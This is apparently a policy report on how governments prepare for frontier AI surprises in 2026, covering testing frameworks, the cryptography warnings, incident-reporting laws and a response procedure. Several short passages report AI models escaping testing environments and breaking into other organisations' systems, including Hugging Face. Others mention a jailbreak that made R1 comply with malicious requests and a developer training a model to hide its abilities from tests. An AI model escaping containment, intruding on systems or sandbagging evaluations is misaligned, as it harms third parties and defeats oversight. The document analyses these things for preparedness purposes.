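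### The framework that companies could not photograph

Officials finished the testing framework by their 1 August deadline. They presented it to selected companies on 4 August but did not let anyone scan or photograph it, so those companies have relied largely on memory, Axios reports. The White House had no plans to publish it. Smaller AI developers complained that this could give the selected companies a head start (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*).

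It was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders could not tell which models it covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing a model with foreign governments. If it does stop them, Britain's AISI could lose the kind of access that produced the best public evidence about Mythos.

Governments have good reason to keep the tests secret, since a developer who knew the questions could train a model to hide what it can do, and an attacker could learn what to look for. That does not justify hiding who must be told, how long a review lasts or how a company can appeal.

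The framework also has no process for companies to report publicly on harm that a model does before its release, although such harm had already occurred. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems during testing, and OpenAI and Meta disclosed similar incidents. A review timed to a model's release can come too late to prevent such incidents.

### The September Accord

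On 29 September, Trump and executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's AI business signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is Trump's preferred name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: controls on what models can do, an internal team to check the controls, an external auditor, and an independent board committee that receives all the reports.

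The Accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, partly to discuss new findings about cryptography. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists what they agreed.

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical controls |
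| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim" to hold a board committee review |

The auditors have no deadline. Trump called the Accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duty, and none of its four layers gives the government access to a model. An auditor who discovered a dangerous new ability would report it to the company's board. The audits could still help officials indirectly, because a company that understands its own models better can brief them more reliably.

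### Should review be compulsory?

The administration defends voluntary review by arguing that heavy regulation would slow American developers and that the leading companies are cooperating anyway. Events in 2026 partly support the second claim, since Anthropic briefed officials about Mythos without being ordered to.

Some critics doubt that the system is voluntary. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only". In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, the lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues see no penalty for staying out, but warn that a company that does may lose government contracts and early access to other firms' models. After the June shutdown, a developer might also join simply to avoid receiving a similar letter. That pressure would be easier to defend if the rules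 were public and applied to everyone.

Others want the law to require review. The Alliance for Secure AI, a non-profit, asked Congress to do this because it expects companies to cut corners, according to California Insider's *Trump signs order seeking voluntary review of top AI models*. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a public legal process based on technical facts, and that the same rules should bind every frontier developer. Large companies can comply with such rules more easily than small ones, so Anthropic has an interest in supporting them. But it had also just lost its best product for 18 days under a process with no published rules.

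The strongest argument for a legal duty is that some companies may not want to cooperate. A voluntary system gives the least warning about developers that are careless, short of money or hostile to the government in power. It also covers only developers within Washington's reach, though an American law would have much the same limit.

### What existed beforehand

Government bodies built for gradual AI progress or ordinary software flaws still proved useful when Mythos appeared. AISI had its tests ready and published results within weeks. CAISI, which the Biden administration had founded under another name, could also start quickly because Anthropic had been working with American officials on pre-release testing for nearly two years. CISA could already give binding orders to other agencies.

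Anthropic and the government improvised nearly everything else. Anthropic drew up its own list of defenders, and the Treasury called the banks together at short notice. This worked well for passing on a warning, which took one meeting. It worked badly for deciding which agencies should have the model, where CISA waited two months. It worked worst for the June shutdown, when officials used an export law to deal with a fault in a product's safeguards.

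The June order replaced some of this with a procedure. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that officials expected the procedure to resemble the evaluations already under way. If so, its main benefit may be to settle in advance who tests the model and when. It does not settle who can use the model for defence afterwards, which was CISA's problem in April.

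## The cryptography warnings of December 2026

In the months before December 2026, researchers testing unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in the mathematics of encryption methods that help protect the internet. Because the weaknesses are mathematical, vendors cannot patch them as they can the software flaws that Claude Mythos found. Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government, which warned the public on 2 December without naming the methods.

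### Why nobody can patch it

Public-key cryptography lets two computers that have never been in contact agree on a secret key, even if someone is listening. It relies on calculations that are easy to do but very hard to reverse. In RSA, an older method still in wide use, anyone can multiply two large prime numbers, but nobody has published a quick way to recover them from the product. In elliptic-curve cryptography, a computer multiplies a point P on a curve by a secret number k and publishes the result, Q = kP. An attacker who could work out k from P and Q could impersonate the computer or read its messages. Nobody has proved that either problem is hard, but people trust these methods because decades of attempts to break them have failed.

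Heartbleed existed because programmers left out a check, and adding it fixed the flaw. If someone finds a faster way to work out k, every program that uses the curve is at risk, even if its code has no mistakes. The lasting fix is to switch those programs to different mathematics.

A faster attack can still be far too slow to use. The best published attack on a typical 256-bit curve takes about 2^128 steps. If someone found one that took 2^100 steps, cryptographers would call the curve broken, because the new attack would be 268 million times faster. But a computer doing a billion billion steps a second would still need about 40,000 years to finish it. If a later improvement cut the work to 2^80 steps, the same computer would need two weeks. Officials can therefore be right to say both that a weakness is serious and that nobody is in danger yet.

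The replacement for RSA and elliptic curves already exists. It is called *post-quantum cryptography* and uses different mathematics. According to The Information's *NSA Advises Immediate Switch to Post-Quantum Cryptography After AI Findings*, the shift to it began in about 2016 because a large quantum computer, which nobody has built, could break both RSA and elliptic curves. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets the main standards.

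Switching to post-quantum cryptography is slow because many of the steps depend on earlier ones. According to R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026), an operator has to list every place it uses encryption and set up new authorities to issue certificates before it can reissue the certificates and sign its software again. The whole process takes months to years. As of September, only 16 post-quantum products had the certification that federal buyers look for. Some devices have the old method built into their hardware, and their owners may have to replace them.

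Switching also does nothing for messages that an adversary has already recorded. In NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2023), three US agencies warned that attackers could collect sensitive data now and decrypt it later. The cryptographer Michele Mosca reduced the problem to an inequality. Let m be the years until a system switches, s the years its data must stay secret, and a the years until an adversary can use the attack. Everything sent before the switch is safe only if

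m + s < a

A hospital that switches encryption methods in four years and must protect its records for 20 is relying on the attack remaining impractical for 24 years. Signatures are less urgent in this respect because a forged signature is useful only while someone still accepts the old method.

### Six days of statements

| Date | Who spoke | What it concerned | How they described the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
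| 30 November | Anthropic | Post-quantum standards | No practical consequences today |
| 2 December | NSA | Some systems in use | "Significant threat" |
| 2 December | NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office | Some cryptography in use | No "immediate and widespread threat" |
| 3 December | Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) | Algorithms in use | "No immediate threat" |
| 3 December | NIST | Anthropic's reported research | Still confident in the post-quantum standards |
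| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI | Some internet cryptography | No immediate threat to the public |

Anthropic's 30 November announcement concerned lattices, which are regular grids of points. In hundreds of dimensions, it is extremely hard to solve problems such as finding the grid point nearest to a given position, and two of NIST's new standards depend on this difficulty. An unreleased model had found a theoretical attack that would need a quantum computer. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that Anthropic showed the results to the government and to an outside panel, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, before publishing them. Outside cryptographers judged the results interesting but no threat to cryptography in use.

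Two days later the NSA (2026) told operators of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, because AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting systems in use. In their joint statement, the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office called for faster upgrades but saw no immediate and widespread threat. Eight technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Apple, endorsed the move the same day. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) quotes the cryptographer Edoardo Persichetti, who called such a warning "quite rare".

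On 5 December the two companies confirmed in a statement (Anthropic, 2026) that the government had been referring to their findings. They wrote that the weaknesses "have always existed", that they had reported them promptly, and that they had consulted officials on what to disclose and when.

### How two findings became one story

Shortly after Anthropic cast some doubt on the new standards, the NSA told everyone to adopt them quickly. A reader who treated the two announcements as one story would have concluded that the government was recommending weakened encryption.

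Many people connected the NSA's push to Anthropic's papers, including Otto (2026) in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*. *Confused by warnings?* (Kobie, 2026) described the government's advice as a response to the papers. Matishak and Martin were more careful, noting that the NSA had referred to "companies", in the plural, and that its guidance left the lattice standards unchanged. Tangermann's (2026) headline, *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*, went well beyond anything the agency had said.

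One more sentence on 2 December saying that the discoveries did not concern the post-quantum standards would have prevented most of this confusion. Attackers would have learned almost nothing from it, since the NSA was recommending those standards anyway. NIST did not clear up the confusion either. Soghoian (2026) points out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that NIST's statement of confidence appears to cover only the published lattice work.

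The two statements appear to disagree about the danger because they were written for different readers. The NSA signed both, although Kobie wrote that the American agencies could not agree. One statement advised owners of classified systems, whose secrets may have to be kept for decades, while the joint statement was for everyone. A threat can be significant for those owners without being immediate or widespread. The agencies could have explained this in their press releases but did not.

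### What Britain added

Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's NCSC, gave the clearest early account on 3 December. He told journalists that the discovery was new and valid, concerned algorithms "currently in use", and was separate from Anthropic's lattice research. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the NCSC had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. Whitehouse would not name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers. He referred questions about who had made the discovery to the NSA.

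In 1949 the British collected their own samples of debris from the Soviet atomic test, so their agreement was partly independent evidence. It is unclear whether the NCSC checked the mathematics in 2026 or relied on the NSA's judgement. The date Britain was told is also not public, though the NCSC issued advice on the day of the American warning.

Britain did not change its timetable, under which the most important systems should switch to post-quantum cryptography by the end of 2030. Whitehouse said that about 70% of British internet traffic already had post-quantum protection and that people with automatic updates would get it without doing anything. The remaining traffic probably involves many of the systems that are hardest to update. Kobie cites a report that only 27% of companies were on course to have the necessary protection in time.

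### The five dates

| Date | What the public record shows |
|---|---|
| The capability exists | Unknown: "in recent months" before 5 December 2026 |
| A responsible office learns of it | Unknown, but by 2 December |
| Confirmation | Unknown, but by 3 December, when Britain called the discovery valid |
| The public learns | 2 December, without the details |
| A defence is in place | Not yet: the two companies aim for the first half of 2027 |

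The first date marks when it became possible to find the weaknesses, which have existed as long as the methods themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI said they would not publish exact discovery timelines, so outsiders cannot calculate how much lead time the government had.

The only clue that the NSA may have known about the discovery before the public warning is a Reuters story, carried in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). It reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. One anonymous source said that Anthropic's pause began in October. If the discovery prompted the request, the NSA knew about it between 32 and 62 days before the warning. But the request could have been a general precaution, or a response to the lattice work. The new post-quantum measures that the NSA (2026) announced on 1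 October are not evidence that it knew earlier, because they implemented an executive order from June.

The agencies used some of the time to prepare guidance and line up industry support. They seem to have prepared less for the obvious question of whether this was Anthropic's lattice attack. In 1949, Kennan's colleagues spent an evening drafting answers to questions like that.

The other end of the interval is a little clearer. Anthropic and OpenAI aim to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, between 30 and 210 days after the public warning, and to move critical systems sooner. Both companies can update much of their own software quickly. The June order gives federal agencies until 2030 to protect key exchange in their most important systems, until 2031 for signatures and until 2035 for everything else. NIST has promised a faster timetable for retiring the old methods.

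R Street adds that any agency that still had to be told in December to list its encryption had already ignored the June order and the instructions in the White House's *Execution of the Migration to Post Quantum Cryptography* (2026). As with CISA and Mythos, early information would not have helped much if the routine work was late.

### Bitcoin and the rumours

Bitcoin owners authorise payments with elliptic-curve signatures, and Bitcoin's price fell sharply after the 2 December warning. The NSA's guidance probably contributed to the fall. It told operators to remove several methods that the agency had not approved for national security systems, including some that cryptocurrencies use. But the NSA did not say that anyone had weakened these methods.

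The companies' reassurance lifted bitcoin's price only briefly. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that bitcoin rose on 5 December from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700, then lost the gain by mid-afternoon. Traders still did not know whether elliptic curves were affected. The fall shows how worried they were, but it is poor evidence of whether the curves were flawed.

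People also speculated that banks and large parts of the internet were days or weeks from being vulnerable, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026). Experts interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. Some of the alarm was useful, since Google and Mozilla sped up their own moves. Soghoian worries that others will rush and take important systems down. R Street likewise supports starting immediately but expects that trying to finish immediately would cause outages.

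### Should the details stay secret?

A published attack would work against every system that had not yet switched encryption, possibly for years, and against recorded traffic indefinitely. Defenders also need the details less than they would for an ordinary flaw, because an operator can list the encryption it uses and order new equipment without knowing how the attack works. R Street notes that the defensive steps are the same however urgent the discovery makes them.

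Knowing which method is weak would still help operators decide what to replace first, if they cannot replace everything at once, and what to trust as a temporary measure. The NSA gave partial guidance on temporary measures by suggesting larger versions of established methods, such as 3,072-bit RSA.

That advice may also have hinted at what had been discovered. According to Soghoian, Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used encryption library, inferred from the algorithms the NSA had flagged that the discovery might be a way to attack 256-bit elliptic curves with ordinary computers. Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him one such curve, P-256, was "broken" in the cryptographers' sense. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, which had received a briefing, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. If Valsorda and Schneier are right, the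 secrecy now hides little from a capable attacker except the method, but if they are wrong, defenders may be fixing the wrong systems first.

Secrecy also loses value if others can make the same discovery. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months, although they have not said whether these were the same ones. A Reuters source mentioned estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. If Anthropic made its discovery by the end of October, a rival 90 days behind could repeat it by late January, possibly before either company has finished switching. This comparison is rough because a rival also has to look in the right place, although since the warning of 2 December every rival has known that there is something to find.

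Outsiders also cannot be sure whom to believe. Without access to the findings, they cannot check that the threat is not immediate, and the NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them. Soghoian asks whether the agency already knew of the weaknesses, which outsiders cannot determine either. He wants NIST to speak for the government and cryptographers to be free to discuss what they learn in briefings. As he understands it, those who know the details have had to promise secrecy.

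Anthropic's handling of the lattice papers suggests a way to do part of this. Anthropic let an outside panel examine the papers, and the panel gave its own view. A similar panel could study the secret findings and publish only its judgement of how urgent they are. Its members could still leak the findings, but two companies and at least two governments already know them, so a few more readers would probably add little risk.

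Officials have a strong case for keeping the method secret, at least until the most important systems have switched algorithms. Their case for hiding the names of the affected algorithms is weaker, and it weakens further as the guesses spread. They may have a good reason they cannot give, for example that the names would make the method obvious to a specialist.

Stopping the research is harder to defend. Reuters reported that the NSA is considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and give it a "first look" at important findings, but could not establish whether the rules would be binding. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide who sees such work and when. But Soghoian told Reuters that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math", and OpenAI and Anthropic argued in their joint statement that finding weaknesses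 early gives defenders time and that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries.

A pause would make more sense if the main danger were leaks from American laboratories, but the companies have already restricted access to their findings. Against rivals elsewhere, a pause mostly delays defenders, by nearly two months so far at Anthropic, according to one source. Requiring clearances could even prevent foreign cryptographers from seeing their own results. Letting the government see findings first is more reasonable, but if only the NSA received them, each new weakness would go first to an agency that could exploit it. NIST or CISA should receive each finding at the same time.

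The lattice papers are a reason to prepare for another change of algorithms. *Cryptographic agility* (2026), from Britain's NCSC, advises organisations to build the ability to change algorithms into their migration. Doing so will make the current switch more expensive, but organisations will not have to start again with a list of every device if someone improves the lattice attack.

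## Preparing a government for the next AI surprise

Anthropic and OpenAI found the weaknesses behind the December cryptography warnings while testing unreleased models. No agency could have detected them from outside the companies, which is the main difference from 1949.

### Where the comparison with the bomb breaks down

An open-air nuclear test sends debris across borders, but a model that can break into computers leaves no such trace until someone uses it. In 1948 a chemist could also sample ponds in Alaska and, finding no debris, conclude that the Soviets had not yet tested a bomb in the air. No sample can show that every company's unreleased models are harmless, so officials can conclude very little from a year without bad news.

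Governments also have less time after the first success with AI than they had with nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 but began making bombs in large numbers only in 1953. A trained model is a file of numbers, called *weights*, and a thief who gets the file can run as many copies as their computers can handle. If a developer publishes the weights, nobody can recall them.

A model can be dangerous in several ways. Testers find only the abilities they look for, and others turn up after release. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a scenario in which a developer publishes a model's weights because its safeguards passed the safety tests. Within a few months someone finds a cheap way around the safeguards, and the model can help people make biological weapons. The scenario is hypothetical, but in June 2026, three days after Claude Fable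 5's release, officials had a report of a way around some of its safeguards.

The human side of the older cases applies better to frontier AI. Specialists still tend to know about a dangerous capability before officials do, and officials can still fail to act when told.

### What outsiders can still observe

Training the largest models takes so much computing power that it is hard to hide. New York's AI safety law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). If an advanced chip manages about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a training run of that size needs

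10^26 / (4 × 10^14 × 86,400) ≈ 2.9 million chip-days

or about 32,000 chips for 90 days. A government can probably find a building with that many chips from purchases and electricity use. It cannot tell from outside what the chips are calculating, and developers keep finding ways to get more from each one. The analysts who counted Soviet uranium had the same trouble with forecasting from inputs.

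Publications and released models are easier to study, but they show only what a developer has chosen to make public, and incidents can reveal more. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Small Wars Journal's *The Gathering AI Storm and Challenge to Stability* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered break-ins by its own models only when this news prompted it to check its past tests. An office that hears of one such incident should therefore ask every other developer to search its records the same day.

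The incidents were not fully independent evidence, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all worked with the same Israeli start-up, which may have left the testing environment connected to the internet by mistake. Evidence from the two laboratories in 1949 was not fully independent either, because they shared the Air Force's filters. But an open connection would explain only how the models got out. They still had to break into the other systems.

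### Was DeepSeek's R1 a Sputnik moment?

DeepSeek had no obligation to warn the American government before it released R1 on 20 January 2025, and it didn't. But it had hardly hidden its work. It released a preview of R1 on 20 November 2024, and in December it published V3, the model on which it built R1, with a detailed technical report. The Hoover Institution says the signs had been visible for months in academic papers, patents and commercial activity, and calls the shock a "failure of imagination and engagement".

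Investors mostly missed the signs. On 27 January, a week after R1's release, the chipmaker Nvidia lost 17% of its market value, nearly $600 billion. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had just called it "AI's Sputnik moment".

The comparison with Sputnik fits the reaction to R1 better than it fits R1 itself. Sputnik came before any American satellite, whereas R1 roughly matched a model that OpenAI had previewed four months earlier. R1 alarmed people because the American lead seemed so small and the model seemed to have cost so little. The widely quoted figure of $5.6 million covered only V3's final training run and left out staff, research and failed experiments. Still, like Sputnik, R1 showed the public something that specialists could have told officials months before.

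Monitoring computing power would not have helped much. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) and each token (a word or piece of a word). V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

which is a thirtieth of New York's threshold. DeepSeek reported using 2,048 chips, few enough to go unnoticed among the many data centres that do ordinary work.

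Anyone could download R1 once it was released, so the American government could test it without permission. CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek's models on 30 September 2025, 253 days after R1's release but only about six weeks after the release of V3.1, the newest model it tested. CAISI found that the best American model beat V3.1 on almost every test, with the largest gaps in software engineering and hacking. When testers used a common trick for bypassing safeguards, an updated R1 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

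The second finding matters mainly to businesses that build products on R1, because an attacker who has a model's weights can train away its safeguards. A model's capabilities without those safeguards matter more for national security. CAISI belongs to a department that promotes American AI abroad, so it should publish enough about its tests for others to repeat them.

By mid-2026 the gap looked smaller. The Small Wars Journal essay says that companies were soon using two downloadable Chinese models, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.7, with abilities like those of Claude Mythos. This is one author's judgement, but a government could check it within days, and see how much of the head start was left, by giving such models the tests that Britain's AISI gave Mythos.

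### Who has to tell the government

For unreleased models, officials depend on someone inside the company or on a rule that makes the company report.

| Route | What sets off a report | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal framework | The developer's choice | None | In use, but unpublished |
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | In force since January 2026 |
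| New York | Critical safety incident | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
| European Union | Serious incident | "Without undue delay" | In force since August 2025 |
| US-China channel | "Serious" incident, undefined | None | Agreed in September 2026 |

California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, according to the text of the law reproduced by Counsel Stack. That is as long as all the delays in the earlier 30-day example combined. New York's shorter deadline runs from when a developer knows enough for a "reasonable belief" that an incident has happened, under New York State Senate's *§ 1422. Reporting*. Developers who sign the European Commission's 2025 code of practice accept fixed limits, from 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. The Commission was due to gain the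 power to enforce the EU reporting duty in August 2026. Illinois has also passed a law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

How the laws define an incident matters more than how quickly they require it to be reported. In both states, most kinds of critical safety incident involve death, injury or catastrophic damage. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, California's government said the incident fell below the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The discovery that Claude Mythos could find thousands of software flaws would not have counted either, because finding an ability in a test is not an incident.

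The closest thing to a duty to report abilities is a rule that large developers must send both states summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. If a company assessed a new ability just after sending one summary, the states might not hear of it for another three months. That is slightly longer than the whole American head start with Mythos, which by one rough measure lasted 85 days.

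State offices are allowed, but not required, to share what they learn with the federal government, and they do not run the systems most at risk. The California and New York laws both exempt the reports from public records requests, which protects sensitive details. The public will get only anonymised totals, starting on 1 January 2027 in California and a year later in New York.

California may soon require more of AI developers. In August, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen its law (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) sets out recommendations from November for wider incident reporting, independent testing throughout training and use, and a power to order an emergency shutdown. This power would need clear rules, given how the federal shutdown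 in June went, and it could not stop copies of a model that people had already downloaded.

Employees can report findings that a company would rather not disclose. Federal officials were still relying on volunteers in December, and nobody knows how many findings companies have withheld. But California's whistleblower protection mainly covers staff whose job is to manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. An engineer who discovers a dangerous ability while working on something else may have no protection.

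### The channel to Beijing

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI alert system to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the talks left out American controls on chip exports, which probably made agreement easier. Within a week, both governments had announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue that would meet in November (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). In November, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

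As of 17 November, the public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The channel is probably most useful for accidents. If a model escapes and starts attacking computers in both countries, each government needs to know quickly that the other did not order the attack. Neither government is likely to report a secret ability that gives it an advantage, so the channel would not have warned Washington of R1 or Beijing of Mythos.

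### Which proposals fit the record?

Wasil and colleagues divide preparedness into detecting a threat, telling senior officials who understand it, and responding. Most of the ten proposals they made in 2024 have not been carried out. The second step deserves more attention than it gets. More reporting would not have put an analyst on duty before India's 1998 tests or given CISA access to Mythos any sooner.

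The cheapest proposal is for officials to interview developers' employees regularly. This would take a few trained people, and it could have revealed Mythos early, since some of Anthropic's partners were using the model weeks before the announcement. Another proposal is to place government auditors inside the companies, as nuclear regulators do at power stations. Auditors would see more, but they would cost more and might come to share the company's outlook.

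Industry capture is a real danger because so few people have the expertise. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) advises California on how to run its law. One of the report's 13 writers has since joined Anthropic, another the state office that receives the incident reports, and an adviser has gone to OpenAI. Nothing suggests any of them acted improperly. A government that wants independent auditors will still have to pay them well, rotate them between companies and restrict the jobs they can take next.

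In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, recommended that CAISI lead the government's work on AI risks, a role the June order did not give it. CNAS also advised drafting a plan for compulsory testing and information sharing in case voluntary arrangements failed. Drafting the plan would cost little, and it would keep officials from repeating the situation of 1950, when they had a strategy but no costed programme. A finished plan might tempt officials to use it, but publishing the draft, with the conditions that would bring it into force, would reduce that risk.

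CNAS also proposes that AI companies help write CISA's response plans. These companies know their models best, but the largest can most easily spare the staff, so the plans may suit those firms more than others. Hospitals and water companies should help write the plans too, because they have to carry them out.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that, under the June order, the NSA's director both sets the secret standard for a "covered frontier model" and decides which models meet it. It proposes that government-funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the NSA's work. These centres already have secure buildings and do not depend on developers' money. But they have long worked for the agencies they would be checking, so they are less independent of the NSA than of the companies, and a second assessor from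 outside defence would help.

The Federation concedes that an extra assessor takes time, which matters when the government has at most 30 days with a model before its release to partners. But the delay can be short, as in 1949, when Vannevar Bush's panel reported one day after the Air Force's detection unit did. Secrecy does not prevent outside review either, because outsiders with clearances can examine a classified test. The Federation's other proposal, public criteria for who gets early access to a model, would reveal nothing about the test.

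Every measure that brings in more warnings will also bring in more false ones. An AI office can tolerate them, as the Air Force's unit did, if it first responds to a tip with a phone call and a test, and reserves shutdowns for confirmed findings.

Some protections do not depend on advance warning. The Small Wars Journal essay recommends that essential services keep several fallbacks, including ways to operate without computers. These fallbacks are expensive to maintain and easy to cut in a year without emergencies, but they help in a power failure as well as an AI attack.

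### A procedure for the office in charge

Most of the work comes before the event.

1. Name one official, and a deputy, who can order emergency precautions at any hour. Write down the legal power they would use and draft the orders.
2. Keep a list of essential systems with the names and phone numbers of the people who run them. Ring a sample every few months.
3. Run the same tests on every important model, including foreign ones on the day their weights come out, so that a new result has something to stand beside.
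4. Agree in writing with developers what they will report and when, who will see it, and which agencies will get the model for defence. Bar the use of their reports for spying or attack.
5. Choose outside experts and get them their clearances now.
6. Hold a drill twice a year, and base one of the two on a danger the office was not set up to handle.

On the first day, the duty officer writes down what the office knows, who told it and who else knows. The office immediately tells whoever can fix the problem, even if the finding may turn out to be wrong, and asks other developers whether they have seen the same thing. It also takes any precaution that is cheap and easy to reverse.

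In the first week, two groups check the finding, and at least one of them should use its own equipment and methods. A third group estimates the earliest date someone else could have the same ability, because a plan based on the most likely date may come too late. The official in charge decides on temporary measures without waiting for certainty. The press office drafts a statement that also lists which systems are safe, information that was missing on 2 December.

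By the end of the first month, the office should be counting protected systems rather than orders sent. It gives operators lists of the machines they have missed, an approach that worked after Heartbleed. It also sets an expiry date for each emergency order and a date for reconsidering whether to keep each secret. Someone who did not run the response then reconstructs the five dates and publishes as many as possible.

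### Thirty days' notice for sixty-three days' work

In a hypothetical case, an AI developer tells the office on day 0 that its unreleased model can take over a type of remote-control device installed at 4,000 water plants. A foreign rival could publish a model with the same ability as early as day 30.

The office takes 6 days to confirm the finding and 3 to pass it to the device's maker, which needs 14 more to write a patch. On day 23 technicians start visiting 100 plants a day, and they finish on day 63. Meanwhile ministers take until day 15 to decide whether to order other precautions.

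On day 30, 3,300 plants are still unprotected. The number falls by 100 a day, so the total exposure, counted as plants multiplied by days, is

3,300² / (2 × 100) = 54,450 plant-days

The office could change one thing at a time.

| Change | Last plant protected | Days late | Exposure in plant-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Day 63 | 33 | 54,450 |
| Tell the maker on day 0 | Day 54 | 24 | 28,800 |
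| Get 14 more days' notice | Day 63 | 19 | 18,050 |
| Double the number of technicians | Day 43 | 13 | 16,900 |
| Disconnect the devices first | Day 27 | None | 0 |

In the last row, ministers order the plants on day 15 to disconnect the device and work by hand, and 3,600 plants have done so by day 18. The other 400 have too few staff to do this, so technicians patch them first and finish on day 27. Disconnecting closes the whole gap because most plants no longer have to wait for a patch or a technician. Telling the maker on day 0 and also doubling the number of technicians would still leave the last plant four days late. Extra notice would be hard to get because the foreign rival has not promised to wait.

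Some plants would have to work by hand for up to 45 days, which is expensive and brings its own risk of mistakes. The plan also depends on preparation. If 1,000 plants could not disconnect, the last would not be safe until day 33. If ministers needed three more weeks to find a legal basis for the order, most plants would disconnect on day 39, nine days late. The office can check beforehand whether water plants can run by hand by asking a few of them to do so for a day. A weakness in encryption might have no such stopgap.
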